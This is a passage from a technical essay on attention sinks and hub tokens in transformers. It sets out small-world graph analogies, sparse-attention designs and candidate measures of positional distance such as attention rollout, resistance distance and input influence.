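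Sinks in LLaDA, Dream and MMaDA can occur anywhere in the text. In LLaDA they form mostly on whitespace and on masked positions (about 37% each) and tend to move right as the model completes the text block by block. In Dream they often start at the rightmost masked position and move left. In MMaDA they mostly stay in the same place. Some heads in LLaDA's deepest layers have one sink for masked tokens and another for all other tokens.

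To see how much the models relied on sinks, Rulli and colleagues blocked attention to the strongest ones in every head and measured accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems:

| Sinks blocked | LLaDA-8B | Dream-7B | MMaDA-8B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 82% | 54% | 85% |
| 1 | 75% | 79% | 53% | 2% |
| 5 | 73% | 78% | 54% | 2% |
| 10 | 55% | 75% | 37% | 1% |

They suggest that a diffusion model can postpone the tokens that a missing sink affects, since it fills in only its most confident predictions. Their method may also have missed some sinks, because it used attention at the previous step to choose which positions to block, and a sink could have moved since then. In any case, the test is a poor way to tell whether sinks relay information, because blocking them ruined Llama's output even though its usual sink, the first token, can't relay anything.

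Masked positions are the most plausible relays in these models. They start with no content and have to gather information from both sides to predict the missing word, while other tokens attend to them. But sinks in diffusion models have short value vectors. Zhang, Xie and colleagues found an average length of 2.36 in LLaDA, against 7.60 for other tokens, and 3.15 against 7.79 in Dream. These are 31% and 40% of the normal length, so the sinks are weak but not empty by the cutoff that Fesser and colleagues used. If an average LLaDA sink receives 90% of the attention, it contributes a vector of length 2.1, while other tokens of average length can contribute at most 0.76 in total. Neither group swapped sink values between texts, so it is still unknown whether the sink's contribution depends on the text.

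In *One Token Is Enough*, Zhang and colleagues proposed a fixed sink, an extra token that every other token can attend to but that can attend only to itself. Like the first token in a causal model, it takes in nothing from the rest of the text, so it can't relay information between other tokens.

Most scores still improved. A model with half a billion parameters went from 35.2% to 48.9% on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, and one three times as large went from 59.5% to 61.3%. A few scores on other tests fell. The smaller model scored about the same on HellaSwag when the token was at the end of the text (48.2%) and when its values were forced to zero in every layer (48.8%). These models seem to have benefited from a good place to put spare attention, and the token doesn't need to pass on any information to provide that. Zhang and colleagues didn't compare their token with one that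 could attend to the text, so a token that relayed information might have helped more.

### Sinks in an image generator

Stable Diffusion 3 generates images by similar gradual refinement, with text and image tokens in one bidirectional sequence. Wu and Summa (2026), in *Attention Sinks in Diffusion Transformers*, found the token that received the most attention in each head at each step. These tokens were mostly near the start of the text prompt, and in a middle layer they received 9.5% of the attention on average.

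When Wu and Summa blocked the sinks, the images matched their prompts as well as before across 553 prompts. The images changed about six times as much as when the same number of random tokens were blocked, but this does not necessarily mean that the sinks had been supplying content. The sequence has more than 4,000 tokens, so a random one receives about 0.02% of the attention on average, and a sink receives roughly 400 times as much. A sixfold difference in the image is small by comparison, although perceptual change need not grow in proportion to attention. Blocking a sink also increases the weight on all the other tokens, which could alter the image even if the sink's own value were zero.

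## Small-world graphs and how far attention resembles them

The argument that hub tokens break locality by position rests on an analogy from graph theory. In many large networks, most links join near neighbours, but a few long-range links put any two nodes within a few steps of each other. In social networks, the standard example, a short chain of acquaintances usually connects two strangers.

### Clustering and path length

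Two numbers characterize a small-world graph. The average path length $L$ is the hop distance averaged over all pairs of nodes. The clustering coefficient $C$ measures how often a node's neighbours are also neighbours of each other. If node $i$ has $d_i$ neighbours with $e_i$ links among them, then

$$C_i = \frac{2e_i}{d_i(d_i-1)}$$

and $C$ is the average of $C_i$ over all nodes. A regular lattice has high clustering and long paths. A random graph has short paths, which grow only with the logarithm of the number of nodes, but almost no clustering. A small-world graph has clustering close to the lattice's and paths close to the random graph's.

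The small-world test is meaningful only for sparse graphs. Nishikawa, Motter and colleagues point out in *Smallest small-world network* that $C$ and $L$ both equal 1 when every node is linked to every other. The permitted links of a bidirectional transformer with full attention form such a graph. To test whether attention forms a small world, one must first discard the weak links, and the result depends on the cutoff.

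Duncan Watts and Steven Strogatz introduced the standard model of small-world graphs in 1998. It starts with a ring in which each node links to its nearest neighbours, then redirects each link to a random node with probability $p$. The graph is a lattice at $p = 0$ and random at $p = 1$. As $p$ increases from 0, path length drops sharply long before clustering does. Newman, Moore and Watts (2000) note in *Mean-field solution of the small-world network model* that a small density of shortcuts is enough to reduce distances to those of a random graph.

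In a ring of 1,000 nodes, each linked to the five nearest nodes on each side, a node's ten neighbours have 30 of the 45 possible links among themselves, so clustering is 0.67. Each hop covers at most five places, so reaching the opposite side takes 100 hops and the average path is about 50. Adding 50 random shortcuts gives many distant pairs a much shorter route. Average clustering stays at about 0.65 because the shortcuts end at no more than 100 nodes.

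### One node linked to all

If we replace the shortcuts with a single new node linked to all 1,000 others, any two nodes on the ring are at most two hops apart. Clustering also rises. The new node is linked to all ten of a node's old neighbours, so 40 of the 55 possible links among that node's neighbours are now present.

| Graph | Clustering of ordinary nodes | Average path length |
|---|---|---|
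| Ring, ten nearest neighbours | 0.67 | 50 |
| The same ring with one hub | 0.73 | 2 |
| Random graph with ten links per node | 0.01 | 3 |

The ring with a hub easily passes the usual test for a small world, because its paths are shorter than the random graph's and its clustering is higher than the lattice's. But every short route between distant nodes goes through the hub. Deleting the hub brings the average path length back to 50, whereas deleting one node from the ring with 50 scattered shortcuts removes only the few shortcuts that end at that node.

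How clustering is averaged also matters more than usual here. Nishikawa and colleagues define clustering as the probability that two nodes with a common neighbour are linked. In the ring with a hub, this probability is only 0.08 when calculated over all such cases, because the hub is the common neighbour in about 90% of them and most pairs of its neighbours are not linked. Averaging node by node hides this because the hub is only one of 1,001 nodes.

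In *Exactly solvable analogy of small-world networks*, Dorogovtsev and Mendes study a ring in which each node is linked to its two nearest neighbours and, with probability $p$, to a central node. Links to the centre have length one half, so two nodes that both have one are a distance of 1 apart. On a ring of 1,000 nodes, the average distance is 250 with no links to the centre, about 85 with ten on average and about 10 with a hundred. The curve of average distance against $p$ closely resembles numerical results for ordinary small-world graphs. The models differ at $p = 1$, where the Watts-Strogatz graph is random and every pair of nodes in this model is at distance 1.

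Their probabilities also give the expected path length between two nodes that are $k$ places apart on the ring. When spokes are sparse and the ring is large, summing over the possible paths gives approximately

$$\ell(k) \approx \frac{1}{p}\Big[1-(1+pk)\,e^{-2pk}\Big]$$

With one node in a hundred linked to the centre, this works out as follows:

| Places apart on the ring | Expected path length |
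|---|---|
| 10 | 10 |
| 50 | 45 |
| 100 | 73 |
| 300 | 99 |
| 500 | 100 |

The hub limits path length to about $1/p$. Distance along the ring is still a good guide to path length for nodes closer together than that, but it is useless for nodes much farther apart. In this model, then, a hub doesn't make positional distance irrelevant unless nearly every node is linked to it.

Nishikawa and colleagues show that, for a given number of shortcuts, average path length is smallest when they all run from one central node to evenly spaced destinations. On a ring of 1,000 nodes, each linked to its two nearest neighbours, ten such shortcuts give an average of 44.6, against about 88 for ten random ones. Much of this gain comes from the even spacing, since ten links from a centre to random nodes give about 85 in the model of Dorogovtsev and Mendes. Graphs with a single centre survive random failures well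 but are vulnerable to a deliberate attack on the centre.

Scale-free graphs have the same weakness. Their number of links per node follows a power law, so a few nodes have very many links, more have a moderately large number, and most have few. They also have short paths, as the review *Critical phenomena in complex networks* (2007) explains. Attention with sinks looks more like the ring with a hub, in which 1,000 nodes have 11 links each, one has 1,000, and none has a number in between. CLIP, similarly, has two or three dominant sinks among 256 patches. To call attention scale-free, one would also need to find medium-sized hubs across a range of sizes.

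### Attention patterns designed around hubs

Some designers have deliberately built a hub into a transformer to save computation. Full attention on $n$ tokens requires about $n^2$ comparisons. If each token attends only to its neighbours, the number of comparisons grows in proportion to $n$, but distant tokens are no longer directly connected. A hub links them again with few extra comparisons. In a survey of transformer designs, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2021) describe added global nodes as a hub for passing information between the other nodes.

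In *Star-Transformer* (2019), each token attends to its immediate neighbours and to one shared node, which attends to every token. Without the shared node, clustering would be zero, because a token's left and right neighbours are not linked. The shared node is linked to both, so two of the three possible links among a token's neighbours exist and clustering rises to 0.67. The shared node therefore produces all the clustering as well as the short paths, and high clustering in such a graph is not evidence of local structure.

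The paper also reports that removing the links to the hub left the model unable to handle long-range dependencies and made it worse on an artificial task and on real ones. The loss was moderate on two of the real tasks, SNLI (judging whether one sentence follows from another) and CoNLL03 (finding names in text), where local features help a lot. The model could still do the artificial task without the ring links.

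*Longformer* (2020) uses a wider sliding window and a few global tokens that the designer picks for the task. In classification, the global token is the one the model uses to produce its answer. In question answering, every token of the question is global. Global tokens attend to the whole text, and the whole text attends to them. Global attention also has its own query, key and value matrices, so the model can learn it differently from local attention.

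Zaheer, Guruganesh and colleagues (2020), in *Big Bird*, began from the graph theory. They treated cheaper attention as the problem of thinning out a complete graph while keeping two properties, short paths and locality. Random links provide the short paths. For locality they turned to the Watts-Strogatz model, whose ring of neighbours is the same thing as a sliding window. They kept all the window links and added random ones, since deleting links would have been inefficient on modern hardware. Then they compared these patterns with full attention on texts of 512 tokens:

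| Attention pattern | Filling in masked words | Question answering (SQuAD) | Sentence inference (MNLI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full (BERT) | 64.2 | 88.5 | 83.4 |
| Random links | 60.1 | 83.0 | 80.2 |
| Window | 58.3 | 76.4 | 73.1 |
| Random links and window | 62.7 | 85.1 | 80.5 |

Adding random shortcuts to the window closed about three-quarters of the gap to full attention on each task. Random links alone also did better than the window alone, which would be surprising if language were mainly local. Zaheer and colleagues judged that the small-world pattern still fell short and added global tokens, so the final design also contains a hub. The comparison has no row for the global tokens, so we can't tell from it how much the hub contributed.

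Zaheer and colleagues added it partly for theoretical reasons. They prove that a transformer can approximate any continuous function on bounded sequences to any desired accuracy if its attention graph contains a star, in which one extra token exchanges attention with all the others. Ordinary tokens don't need to attend to each other. The theorem doesn't establish how large or deep the model must be, and they also describe a natural task for which any sufficiently sparse pattern needs far more layers than full attention.

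### The traffic through one hub

A star has short paths, but every message between ordinary nodes has to pass through the same place. Wang, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *What Dense Graph Do You Need for Self-Attention?*, tried to put a number on this. They assume that each node divides its attention equally among its neighbours. The information payload from node $a$ to node $b$ is then a sum over all shortest paths:

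$$I_{ab} = \sum_{\text{paths}} \; \prod_{v \ne a} \frac{1}{\deg(v)}$$

where $\deg(v)$ is the number of links at $v$ and the product covers every node on the path except the start. They score a graph by the smallest payload between its most distant nodes, divided by a cost, which is the average number of links per node times the longest hop distance.

In a star with 1,000 nodes, the centre divides its attention among 999 others, and each of those attends only to the centre. The payload from one outer node to another is therefore $\frac{1}{999} \times 1$. In a complete graph the direct link carries the same payload, $\frac{1}{999}$, but at a far higher cost:

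| Graph with 1,000 nodes | Payload | Cost | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 1/999 | 999 | 0.000001 |
| Star | 1/999 | 4 | 0.00025 |
| Star, corrected for the bottleneck | 1/998,001 | 4 | 0.00000025 |

Wang and colleagues distrusted the high score in the second row, so they divided the star's payload by $N-1$ because 999 outer nodes share one centre. This removes the star's advantage. The correction is a rule of thumb, and it may count the same problem twice, since the first factor of 1/999 already reflects the centre's divided attention. But they were right to worry about the centre's limited capacity. A hub in Llama 2 7B would have a vector of 4,096 numbers, or about four for each token in a text of 1,000. Each head also has to send the same value vector to every token that attends to the hub.

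The payload formula is revealing for the ring with a hub too. A direct neighbour's payload is 1/11, because each ordinary node has 11 links. A node on the far side of the ring is only one hop further away, but its payload has to pass through a hub that divides its attention among 1,000 nodes:

$$\frac{1}{1000} \times \frac{1}{11} = \frac{1}{11{,}000}$$

That is a thousandth of the neighbour's payload. Payloads differ greatly even between pairs at the same hop distance. Two nodes six places apart are also two hops from each other, but they have five short routes along the ring as well as the one through the hub, and the six routes have a total payload of about 1/24. Distance along the ring therefore still predicts how much one node receives from another, even though no two nodes in this graph are more than two hops apart.

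The calculation depends on equal attention, which trained models don't have. A hub that put half its attention on one node would pass on much more of that node's content and less of the others', so it couldn't do this for all 1,000 nodes at once.

A global node can become a bottleneck, so some designs spread the links across many nodes. Wang and colleagues propose a hypercube, which has no centre. With 1,024 tokens, each would have ten links, and no two would be more than ten hops apart. *Exphormer* (Shirzad, Velingker and colleagues, 2023) uses expander graphs, which are sparse graphs with the same number of random links at every node. These avoid the bottleneck by providing many alternative short paths between distant nodes. *Exphormer* can also include global nodes, and the best combination depends on the dataset.

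Adding BigBird's random links to a window and a hub doesn't necessarily improve the score used by Wang and colleagues, because the extra links dilute each token's attention. They point out that the most successful version of BigBird dropped the random links. BigBird's design began with the Watts-Strogatz model, but that version is closer to a ring with a hub.

### Claims to have found small worlds in language models

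None of this establishes that an ordinary language model, trained with full attention, develops a small-world graph by itself. Three recent papers claim to have measured something of the kind: Sayeedi (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Play Six Degrees of Separation?*, Huang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Looking Inside LLMs*, and Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025), in *Topology of Reasoning*. Their graphs have almost nothing in common:

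| | Nodes | Links | Cutoff | Random baseline | Attention sinks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sayeedi | Tokens of one text | Similar internal vectors | Cosine similarity, varied from 0.75 to 0.91 | None | No removal described |
| Huang and colleagues | Attention heads | Similar activity across questions | Strongest 25% of pairs | Rewired graphs with the same number of links at each node | No tokens among the nodes |
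| Minegishi and colleagues | 200 clusters of reasoning steps | One step following another | None | Formulas for a random graph | No tokens among the nodes |

Only Sayeedi uses positions as nodes. He took passages of 150 to 300 tokens, used a separate model to pick the two words in each passage with the least similar meanings, and looked for a chain of similar vectors between them. He found almost no chains in the early layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B. In layer 24, with a similarity cutoff of 0.81, 7.5% of the pairs had a chain, with an average length of 4.93 hops. Lowering the cutoff to 0.75 raised the share to 48.5%. The claim of "six degrees of separation" therefore covers only the pairs that had a chain. A second table gives 92.4% connected and 3.42 hops for what appears to be the same model, layer and cutoff, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.

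The paper reports no clustering coefficient, which is half of the definition of a small world. The lack of a random baseline is just as serious, because there is a dull explanation for the sudden appearance of links. Suppose every token's vector consists of a component that all tokens share, of length $c$, and an unrelated component of length 1. Every pair then has a cosine similarity of

$$\frac{c^2}{c^2+1}$$

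which passes 0.81 when $c$ reaches about 2.1. At that point all pairs become linked at once, although the tokens have nothing in common except a constant. Attention sinks could contribute to this, since in Llama 2 7B they add nearly the same vector at every position. Subtracting the average vector before measuring similarity would be a simple check.

Even with a perfect baseline, two tokens can have similar vectors without either having affected the other. Two mentions of "river", for example, can be similar because they started from the same entry in the token table. Sayeedi avoids attention weights because sinks distort them, which is reasonable if the aim is to compare meanings. But his similarity graph can't show whether information travels through a hub, or at all.

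Huang and colleagues ask a different question, whether a model's heads are organized like regions of the brain. They recorded each head's queries while the model answered 400 reasoning questions, linked the heads whose activity varied together, and multiplied two ratios:

$$\text{index} = \frac{C}{C_{\text{rand}}} \cdot \frac{E}{E_{\text{rand}}}$$

$E$ is efficiency, the average of one divided by the hop distance. In a graph that keeps 25% of all pairs, $E$ can't exceed $0.25 + 0.75 \times \tfrac12 = 0.625$, and a random graph of several hundred heads will come very close. An index well above 1 must therefore come almost entirely from clustering. The index ranged from 0.92 for Llama 3.2 1B to 1.82 for Qwen3 14B, so the smallest model was no more of a small world than its randomized version. During training, Pythia 6.9B's index rose from 0.68 to 1.01 on the easier questions and from 0.46 to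 1.19 on the harder ones. Models with a higher index also did better on the reasoning test, but that correlation has no bearing on distances between tokens.

In the graphs of Minegishi and colleagues, a path is the route a model takes through its own written reasoning. Models trained to reason had a small-world index about six times that of their base models. Yet their average paths were longer, which is the opposite of what one expects of a small world. The index allows this because it divides one ratio by another:

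$$S = \frac{C/C_{\text{rand}}}{L/L_{\text{rand}}}$$

Enough extra clustering can outweigh any increase in path length in the index. The plain ring of 1,000 nodes, with an average path of 50, has an index of about 4 by these formulas, even though it is the standard example of a graph that is not a small world.

The choice of baseline would matter even more in a graph with a hub. The ring with a hub has an index of about 85 when compared with an ordinary random graph. A baseline that preserves each node's number of links, as Huang and colleagues do, must keep the hub linked to all 1,000 other nodes. The randomized graph then has exactly the same average path length, and only clustering is higher in the original, by a factor of about 3.8. This baseline is better for deciding whether there is anything to explain beyond the hub itself.

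A proper test for positions would link them by the size of the weighted contribution from one to another, keep the direction of each link, compare the result with such a baseline, and repeat the analysis without the sinks. None of the three papers includes such a test.

### Sinks in graph transformers

A graph transformer takes a graph as input, such as a molecule whose atoms serve as the tokens. The number of bonds between two atoms is a natural measure of distance, and there is no first token. In *Why don't Graph Transformers attend to the same token?*, Bismuth (2026) used these properties to find out what is necessary for a sink to form.

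His measure is similar to the one used for language models. An atom is a sink in a head if it gets more than 0.3 of the head's attention on average, which is about seven times an equal share in a molecule of 23 atoms. The sink rate is the largest share of heads in a layer that have the same atom as their sink. It was 0.09 in GRIT, a leading graph transformer, and 0.42 in another model, GraphGPS. In small language models given equally short inputs, it was 0.95 or more.

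Bismuth proves that three things limit the average attention $s_j$ that any node can receive:

$$s_j \le \min\left\{\frac{1}{|\mathcal{O}(j)|},\;\; \lambda_r + (1-\lambda_r)\frac{|B(j,r)|}{n},\;\; \frac{e^{\Delta}}{e^{\Delta}+n-1}\right\}$$

Symmetry is the first limit on sink formation. All the nodes that the model can't distinguish from $j$, written $\mathcal{O}(j)$, must receive equal attention. On a ring of identical atoms, no sink can form whatever the weights, and the trained models spread their attention evenly. A positional encoding that breaks the symmetry was enough to put 99.9% of the attention on one atom.

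The second limit is locality. $\lambda_r$ is the most attention that any node sends further than $r$ links away, and $B(j,r)$ is the set of nodes within that distance of $j$. If each node on the ring of 1,000 sends at most 10% of its attention beyond its ten neighbours, no node can receive more than $0.1 + 0.9 \times \frac{11}{1000} \approx 0.11$ on average. A strongly local head therefore can't have a strong hub, so a model that has both strongly local attention and a strong hub must have them in different heads or layers.

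The last limit is the range of the scores, $\Delta$. For one of 23 atoms to receive 0.3 of the attention, its score has to be about 2.2 above the rest. The gap has to be about 6.1 among 1,000 tokens and about 13 among a million.

Symmetry and locality hardly mattered for real molecules, since few atoms have a twin and most attention went further than one bond. Together, their bounds ruled out a sink in at most 5.1% of heads. The deciding factor was the formula for the attention scores. GRIT adds the query and key instead of taking their dot product, combines the sum with information about the pair, and clips the result, so a very long vector gains almost no extra attention. When Bismuth replaced this formula with a dot product and changed nothing else, the sink rate rose from 0.09 to 0.68.

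The altered model was also much less accurate, which might have caused the result. But two versions with nearly equal accuracy showed the same pattern, with a sink rate of 0.21 using GRIT's scoring and 0.53 using a dot product. Doubling the length of one atom's vector made that atom a sink in up to 38.8% of heads with the dot product and in at most 0.2% without it.

Giving a model a hub doesn't guarantee that the model will use it as a sink. Bismuth added an extra node linked to every atom, much like a register, but GRIT's sink rate stayed at about 0.1. GraphGPS formed many sinks, but usually on an atom rather than the extra node.

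He also tested whether the most-attended atoms mattered, by blocking all attention to them. In the dot-product models, the resulting error was 1.00 to 1.22 times the error from blocking a random atom. In GRIT, blocking them roughly doubled the error, though with a wide margin of uncertainty. The most-attended atoms therefore seemed to matter most in the model with the fewest sinks, which fits the evidence that sinks in language models mostly absorb unneeded attention. Bismuth concludes that sinks are a property of dot-product attention. Dot products can't be the whole cause, because language models that use them lose their sinks when the attention weights no longer have to sum to one, as he acknowledges. His evidence also covers only one alternative scoring formula, in ten-layer models of molecules.

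### From the graph to the model

The ring with a hub roughly describes some bidirectional models. In CLIP's deeper layers, a patch attends mainly to its neighbours and to a few sinks, a pattern similar to the one built into Longformer, although CLIP learned it in training. In a single head, each position's attention weights sum to one, so a position can have at most ten outgoing links if the cutoff is a weight of 0.1. If every position gives 95% of its attention to the sink, only the links to the sink remain, and the graph is a star with short paths but no clustering among the ordinary nodes. With a cutoff close to zero, the same head gives a complete graph. A small-world graph appears only when one combines heads that have sinks with heads that attend locally and uses an intermediate cutoff.

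A graph that combines heads and layers can contain two-hop paths that no information can follow. The links in an ordinary graph all exist at once, so a path can use them in any order, but a hub in a transformer can pass on only what it received in an earlier layer.

Most small-world measures also ignore the direction of links. The one-way version of the Dorogovtsev and Mendes model still has two-way spokes, but the mask in a causal model leaves a first-token sink with only outgoing links. Making such an attention map symmetric before measuring its paths gives every pair of tokens a shortcut that doesn't exist in the model.

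Hop counts also leave out any penalty for passing through the hub. *Braess like Paradox in a Small World Network* (2013) adds a penalty $c$ for crossing the centre of the Dorogovtsev and Mendes model. With two spokes of length one half, the path through the centre has length $1 + c$, so it is a shortcut only between nodes further apart than that on the ring. A null sink passes on almost nothing, so its $c$ would be large enough to make the shortcut practically useless. Distances that include this penalty match attention better than hop counts do.

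Deleting the hub from the ring brings the long paths back at once, but when Lu and colleagues masked the strongest sink in CLIP's middle layers, another patch took its place within a few layers, without any further training. Nishikawa and colleagues anticipated a similar recovery in living networks, where shortcuts that lose their centre might reconnect to nearby nodes and quickly restore the efficient arrangement.

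## Measures of distance that allow for hubs

Premise 5 claims that hubs add a large amount of dependence between distant positions, and that no reasonable change in the measure of distance removes it. The second claim is false if some other measure gives a usable definition of "far away" in a model with hubs. Such a measure should be unaffected by a sink that passes nothing on, reflect a hub that relays information, and still give different values for separations of ten and a thousand tokens.

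### Leaving the hub out

One way to allow for a hub is to measure distance as if it weren't there. In the ring of 1,000 nodes, deleting the hub brings the average path length back to 50. This is harmless in a drawing of a graph, but deleting a hub token from a transformer shifts the attention it received to the remaining tokens.

*Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) works out what this does when the sink is a first token with a value close to zero. Let $B_{ij}$ be the weights that position $i$ would give to the other tokens if the sink didn't exist. The head's output is then

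$$o_i \approx (1-A_{i1}) \sum_{j>1} B_{ij}\,v_j, \qquad 1-A_{i1} = \sigma\Big(\ln \sum_{j>1} e^{s_{ij}} - s_{i1}\Big)$$

where $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The factor in front works like a gate on the head, and deleting the sink forces the gate fully open. A head that gave the sink 10% of its attention becomes 1.1 times as strong. One that gave it 95% becomes 20 times as strong. Deletion therefore amplifies most the heads that the model had turned down, and if those heads spread their remaining attention over the whole text, the model will look much less local than it was.

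Other models adapt when their sinks are removed. *Sink-Aware Pruning for Diffusion Language Models* (2026) suggests that diffusion language models tolerate this because they have other ways of gathering information. CLIP forms a new sink. In both cases, measurements taken after the removal describe a different model from the one in use.

A milder form of deletion replaces the sink's value but keeps its attention weight. Wu and Summa tried both forms in Stable Diffusion 3, and the images still matched their prompts as well as before. Replacing the value with its average is better for measuring distance, because it keeps the gate and removes only the variation in the hub's value. This requires a list of hubs, which in Stable Diffusion 3 changes with the head and the denoising step.

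### Weighting links by what they carry

If the trouble with attention maps is that they show links with nothing on them, one can weight each link by the length of the vector it delivers. A convenient distance is

$$\ell_{ij} = -\ln \frac{\|A_{ij}\,W_O v_j\|}{c}$$

where $c$ is the largest such length in the model. Null sinks then become distant from everything, as they should.

Kobayashi and colleagues found signs that these lengths are meaningful. In BERT, more common words had shorter vectors. The rank correlation between a word's frequency rank (1 for the most common) and its vector length was 0.75, while its attention weight was almost unrelated to frequency. In a German-to-English translation model, words could also be matched with their translations more accurately using the lengths than using the weights.

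But a long vector can be largely the same for every input, like those that DINOv2's broadcasting sinks send. Subtracting the sink's average value $\bar{v}_j$ over many inputs corrects this:

$$\|A_{ij}\,W_O (v_j - \bar{v}_j)\|$$

For a first token that is the same in every text, the corrected length is zero.

The correction doesn't solve a second problem. The vector at position $j$ in layer 20 contains information from other tokens as well as token $j$, so tracing that information back to the input requires following it through all the preceding layers.

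### Attention rollout and flow

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed two ways of doing this. Attention rollout averages the weights over the heads of each layer, mixes in an equal share for the residual stream and multiplies the layers together:

$$R = \bar{A}^{(L)} \cdots \bar{A}^{(2)} \bar{A}^{(1)}, \qquad \bar{A}^{(\ell)} = \tfrac12\big(I + A^{(\ell)}\big)$$

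Rollout attributes a share $R_{ij}$ of position $i$'s final vector to input $j$. Attention flow treats the same weights as pipe capacities and finds the maximum flow from $i$ back to $j$. The smallest weight on a route limits how much it can carry, whereas rollout multiplies all the weights along the route.

Abnar and Zuidema tested attention rollout and attention flow on a six-layer bidirectional model that predicts whether the next verb is singular or plural. They replaced each input word in turn with an unknown-word token and recorded how much the prediction changed. In the last layer, the rank correlation with these changes was 0.29 for raw attention, 0.71 for rollout and 0.70 for flow. They also compared the three methods with gradients on a larger model that classifies the sentiment of film reviews, and all three correlations were below 0.15.

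A hub ruins rollout as a distance, for a reason that takes only a few lines to derive. If every position gives the hub at least a share $a$ of its average attention, any two rows of $\bar{A}^{(\ell)}$ have at least $a/2$ in common. Let $\kappa$ be half the largest total difference between two rows, a quantity known as the Dobrushin coefficient. It can only shrink when matrices of this kind multiply, so

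$$\kappa(R) \le \Big(1-\frac{a}{2}\Big)^{L}$$

With $a = 0.3$ and 24 layers, $\kappa$ is at most 0.02. The rows for the top left and bottom right patches of an image are then almost identical, so under rollout both are almost the same distance from everything else.

Biccari, Huang and Zuazua (2026) prove in *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* that a small $\kappa$ makes $R$ nearly a rank-one matrix whose entries barely depend on the receiving position. In transformers that predict a person's age from blood chemistry, they found that this contraction grew stronger with depth. They also warn that the pattern alone isn't evidence of learning, and that rollout leaves out values, normalization and feed-forward blocks.

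In a causal model, the common row puts all its weight on the hub. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, prove that in a simplified transformer with only attention, the product of the attention matrices puts weight approaching 100% on the first token as layers are added, whatever the text. Sliding windows slow the convergence without preventing it. Suppose every later token gives the first one 80% of its attention. At each layer, rollout leaves the later tokens with 60% of the credit they had, so after 32 layers it credits more than 99.9999% of the last token's vector to the first token. The sink's value vector may be close to zero, but rollout doesn't take values into account.

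Abnar and Zuidema warned about this bias and advised normalizing by the number of tokens that each position can see. That would help with the bias from the mask, but not with a sink that draws far more than an equal share of attention. *AtMan* (2023), which explains predictions by manipulating attention, tried an adapted rollout on a causal model. On a task of locating objects in images, rollout's average precision was 43.6, against 65.5 for *AtMan*'s own method. Most of the attention fell on the last two image patches, perhaps because of the mask. *AtMan* considered attention flow to require too much computation to run on large language models at all, because the computation grows with the fourth power of the length of the text.

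### Resistance distance

Hop distance counts only the shortest path, so a single weak connection through a hub can make two nodes close. Resistance distance accounts for every path. It treats each link as a wire whose conductance is the link's weight, and the distance between two nodes is the electrical resistance between them. Resistances add along a path, and parallel paths lower the total. Commute time, a closely related measure, is the expected number of steps a random walk takes to get from one node to the other and back. It equals the resistance multiplied by twice the total weight of all links.

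These are the values for a ring of 1,000 nodes with links only between neighbours, before and after adding a hub with an equally strong link to every node:

| Places apart | Resistance, ring | Resistance, with hub | Commute time, ring | Commute time, with hub |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.55 | 2,000 | 2,210 |
| 10 | 9.9 | 0.89 | 19,800 | 3,580 |
| 100 | 90 | 0.89 | 180,000 | 3,580 |
| 500 | 250 | 0.89 | 500,000 | 3,580 |

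With the hub, resistance hardly changes with distance after the first few positions. Commute time between neighbours rises, because the hub gives the random walk more nodes to visit. *Understanding Virtual Nodes* (Southern, Di Giovanni and colleagues, 2024) derives the exact change in commute time when a node linked to all the others is added to any graph. In a graph with communities of tightly linked nodes, such a node shortens commute times between communities and may lengthen them within one, according to *Exposition on over-squashing problem on GNNs* (2023).

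Resistance does respond sensibly to the strength of the hub. If each link to the hub has only 1/10,000 of the conductance of a link between neighbours, the resistance between two positions $k$ places apart is roughly $100(1-e^{-k/100})$. It is 9.5 at ten places, 63 at a hundred and 99 at five hundred. Resistance therefore still reflects positional distance for the first few hundred places, and beyond that the hub keeps it nearly constant. *Understanding Oversquashing in GNNs through the Lens of Effective Resistance* (2023) gives another reason to favour the measure, since messages between two nodes in a graph neural network lose less information when the resistance between them is lower.

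Unfortunately, the measure breaks down in large, well-connected graphs even without a hub. von Luxburg, Radl and Hein (2010), in *Hitting and commute times in large graphs are often misleading*, prove that the resistance between nodes $u$ and $v$ then approaches

$$\frac{1}{d_u} + \frac{1}{d_v}$$

where $d_u$ is the total weight of the links at $u$. There are so many routes between the two neighbourhoods that only the links at either end offer any resistance. Every node then has the same nearest neighbour, the one with the most links, which in an attention graph is the hub. They call the result "completely meaningless as a distance on a graph", and in their simulations about 1,000 nodes were often enough to produce it. Their proof requires that the graph have no severe bottleneck and that even the least connected nodes gain links as it grows, so it doesn't cover the sparse ring. Full attention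 is much closer to the case it does cover. Researchers have proposed modified versions that avoid the problem, as *Resistance distance distribution in large sparse random graphs* (2021) notes.

An electrical model also lets information flow in both directions and at any time. It would therefore treat a first-token sink that can only send information, or a hub that receives information a layer too late to pass it on, as a good conductor.

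### Measuring influence directly

The remaining candidate measures how changing the input at position $j$ affects position $i$, which requires no assumptions about which part of the network matters. For small changes, this is the kind of derivative that Barbero and colleagues bounded from above and Maiorca and colleagues measured. It includes values, normalization and feed-forward blocks, and it accounts for the direction of links and the order of layers. Under this measure, neither an empty sink nor a constant one can relay anything.

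When a hub does relay information, the derivative falls with distance only until it reaches a floor. Southern and colleagues prove this for graph networks in which the hub averages all nodes equally and returns the result to them. After one such round, the influence of node $k$ on node $i$ is the same for every $k$ more than two links away. In a graph of 1,000 nodes, each distant node supplies a thousandth of the average, so its individual influence is negligible, but together the distant nodes supply nearly all of the average. If the hub weighted nodes by attention instead, the floor would vary from node to node.

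Derivatives can miss large effects. A head that gives a sink 99.9% of its attention barely responds when one token's vector changes slightly, but a different word at that position might activate it. Replacing whole tokens, as Abnar and Zuidema did, detects such effects, but the result depends on the replacement and can be zero even for information that matters. If a contract states the same date twice, changing only one may leave the prediction unchanged because the model can still use the other.

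More fundamentally, influence differs from dependence. Wentworth's "far away" is about dependence, meaning how much you can learn about one variable from another. Two tokens can be strongly dependent even when neither influences the other, because both received information from a third, such as the first token of the text.

### The hub as a known quantity

Instead of removing a shared cause, one can ask how much two tokens reveal about each other once the cause is known. Suppose every token is the sum of a signal $H$ that all tokens share and some local noise:

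$$X_i = H + \epsilon_i$$

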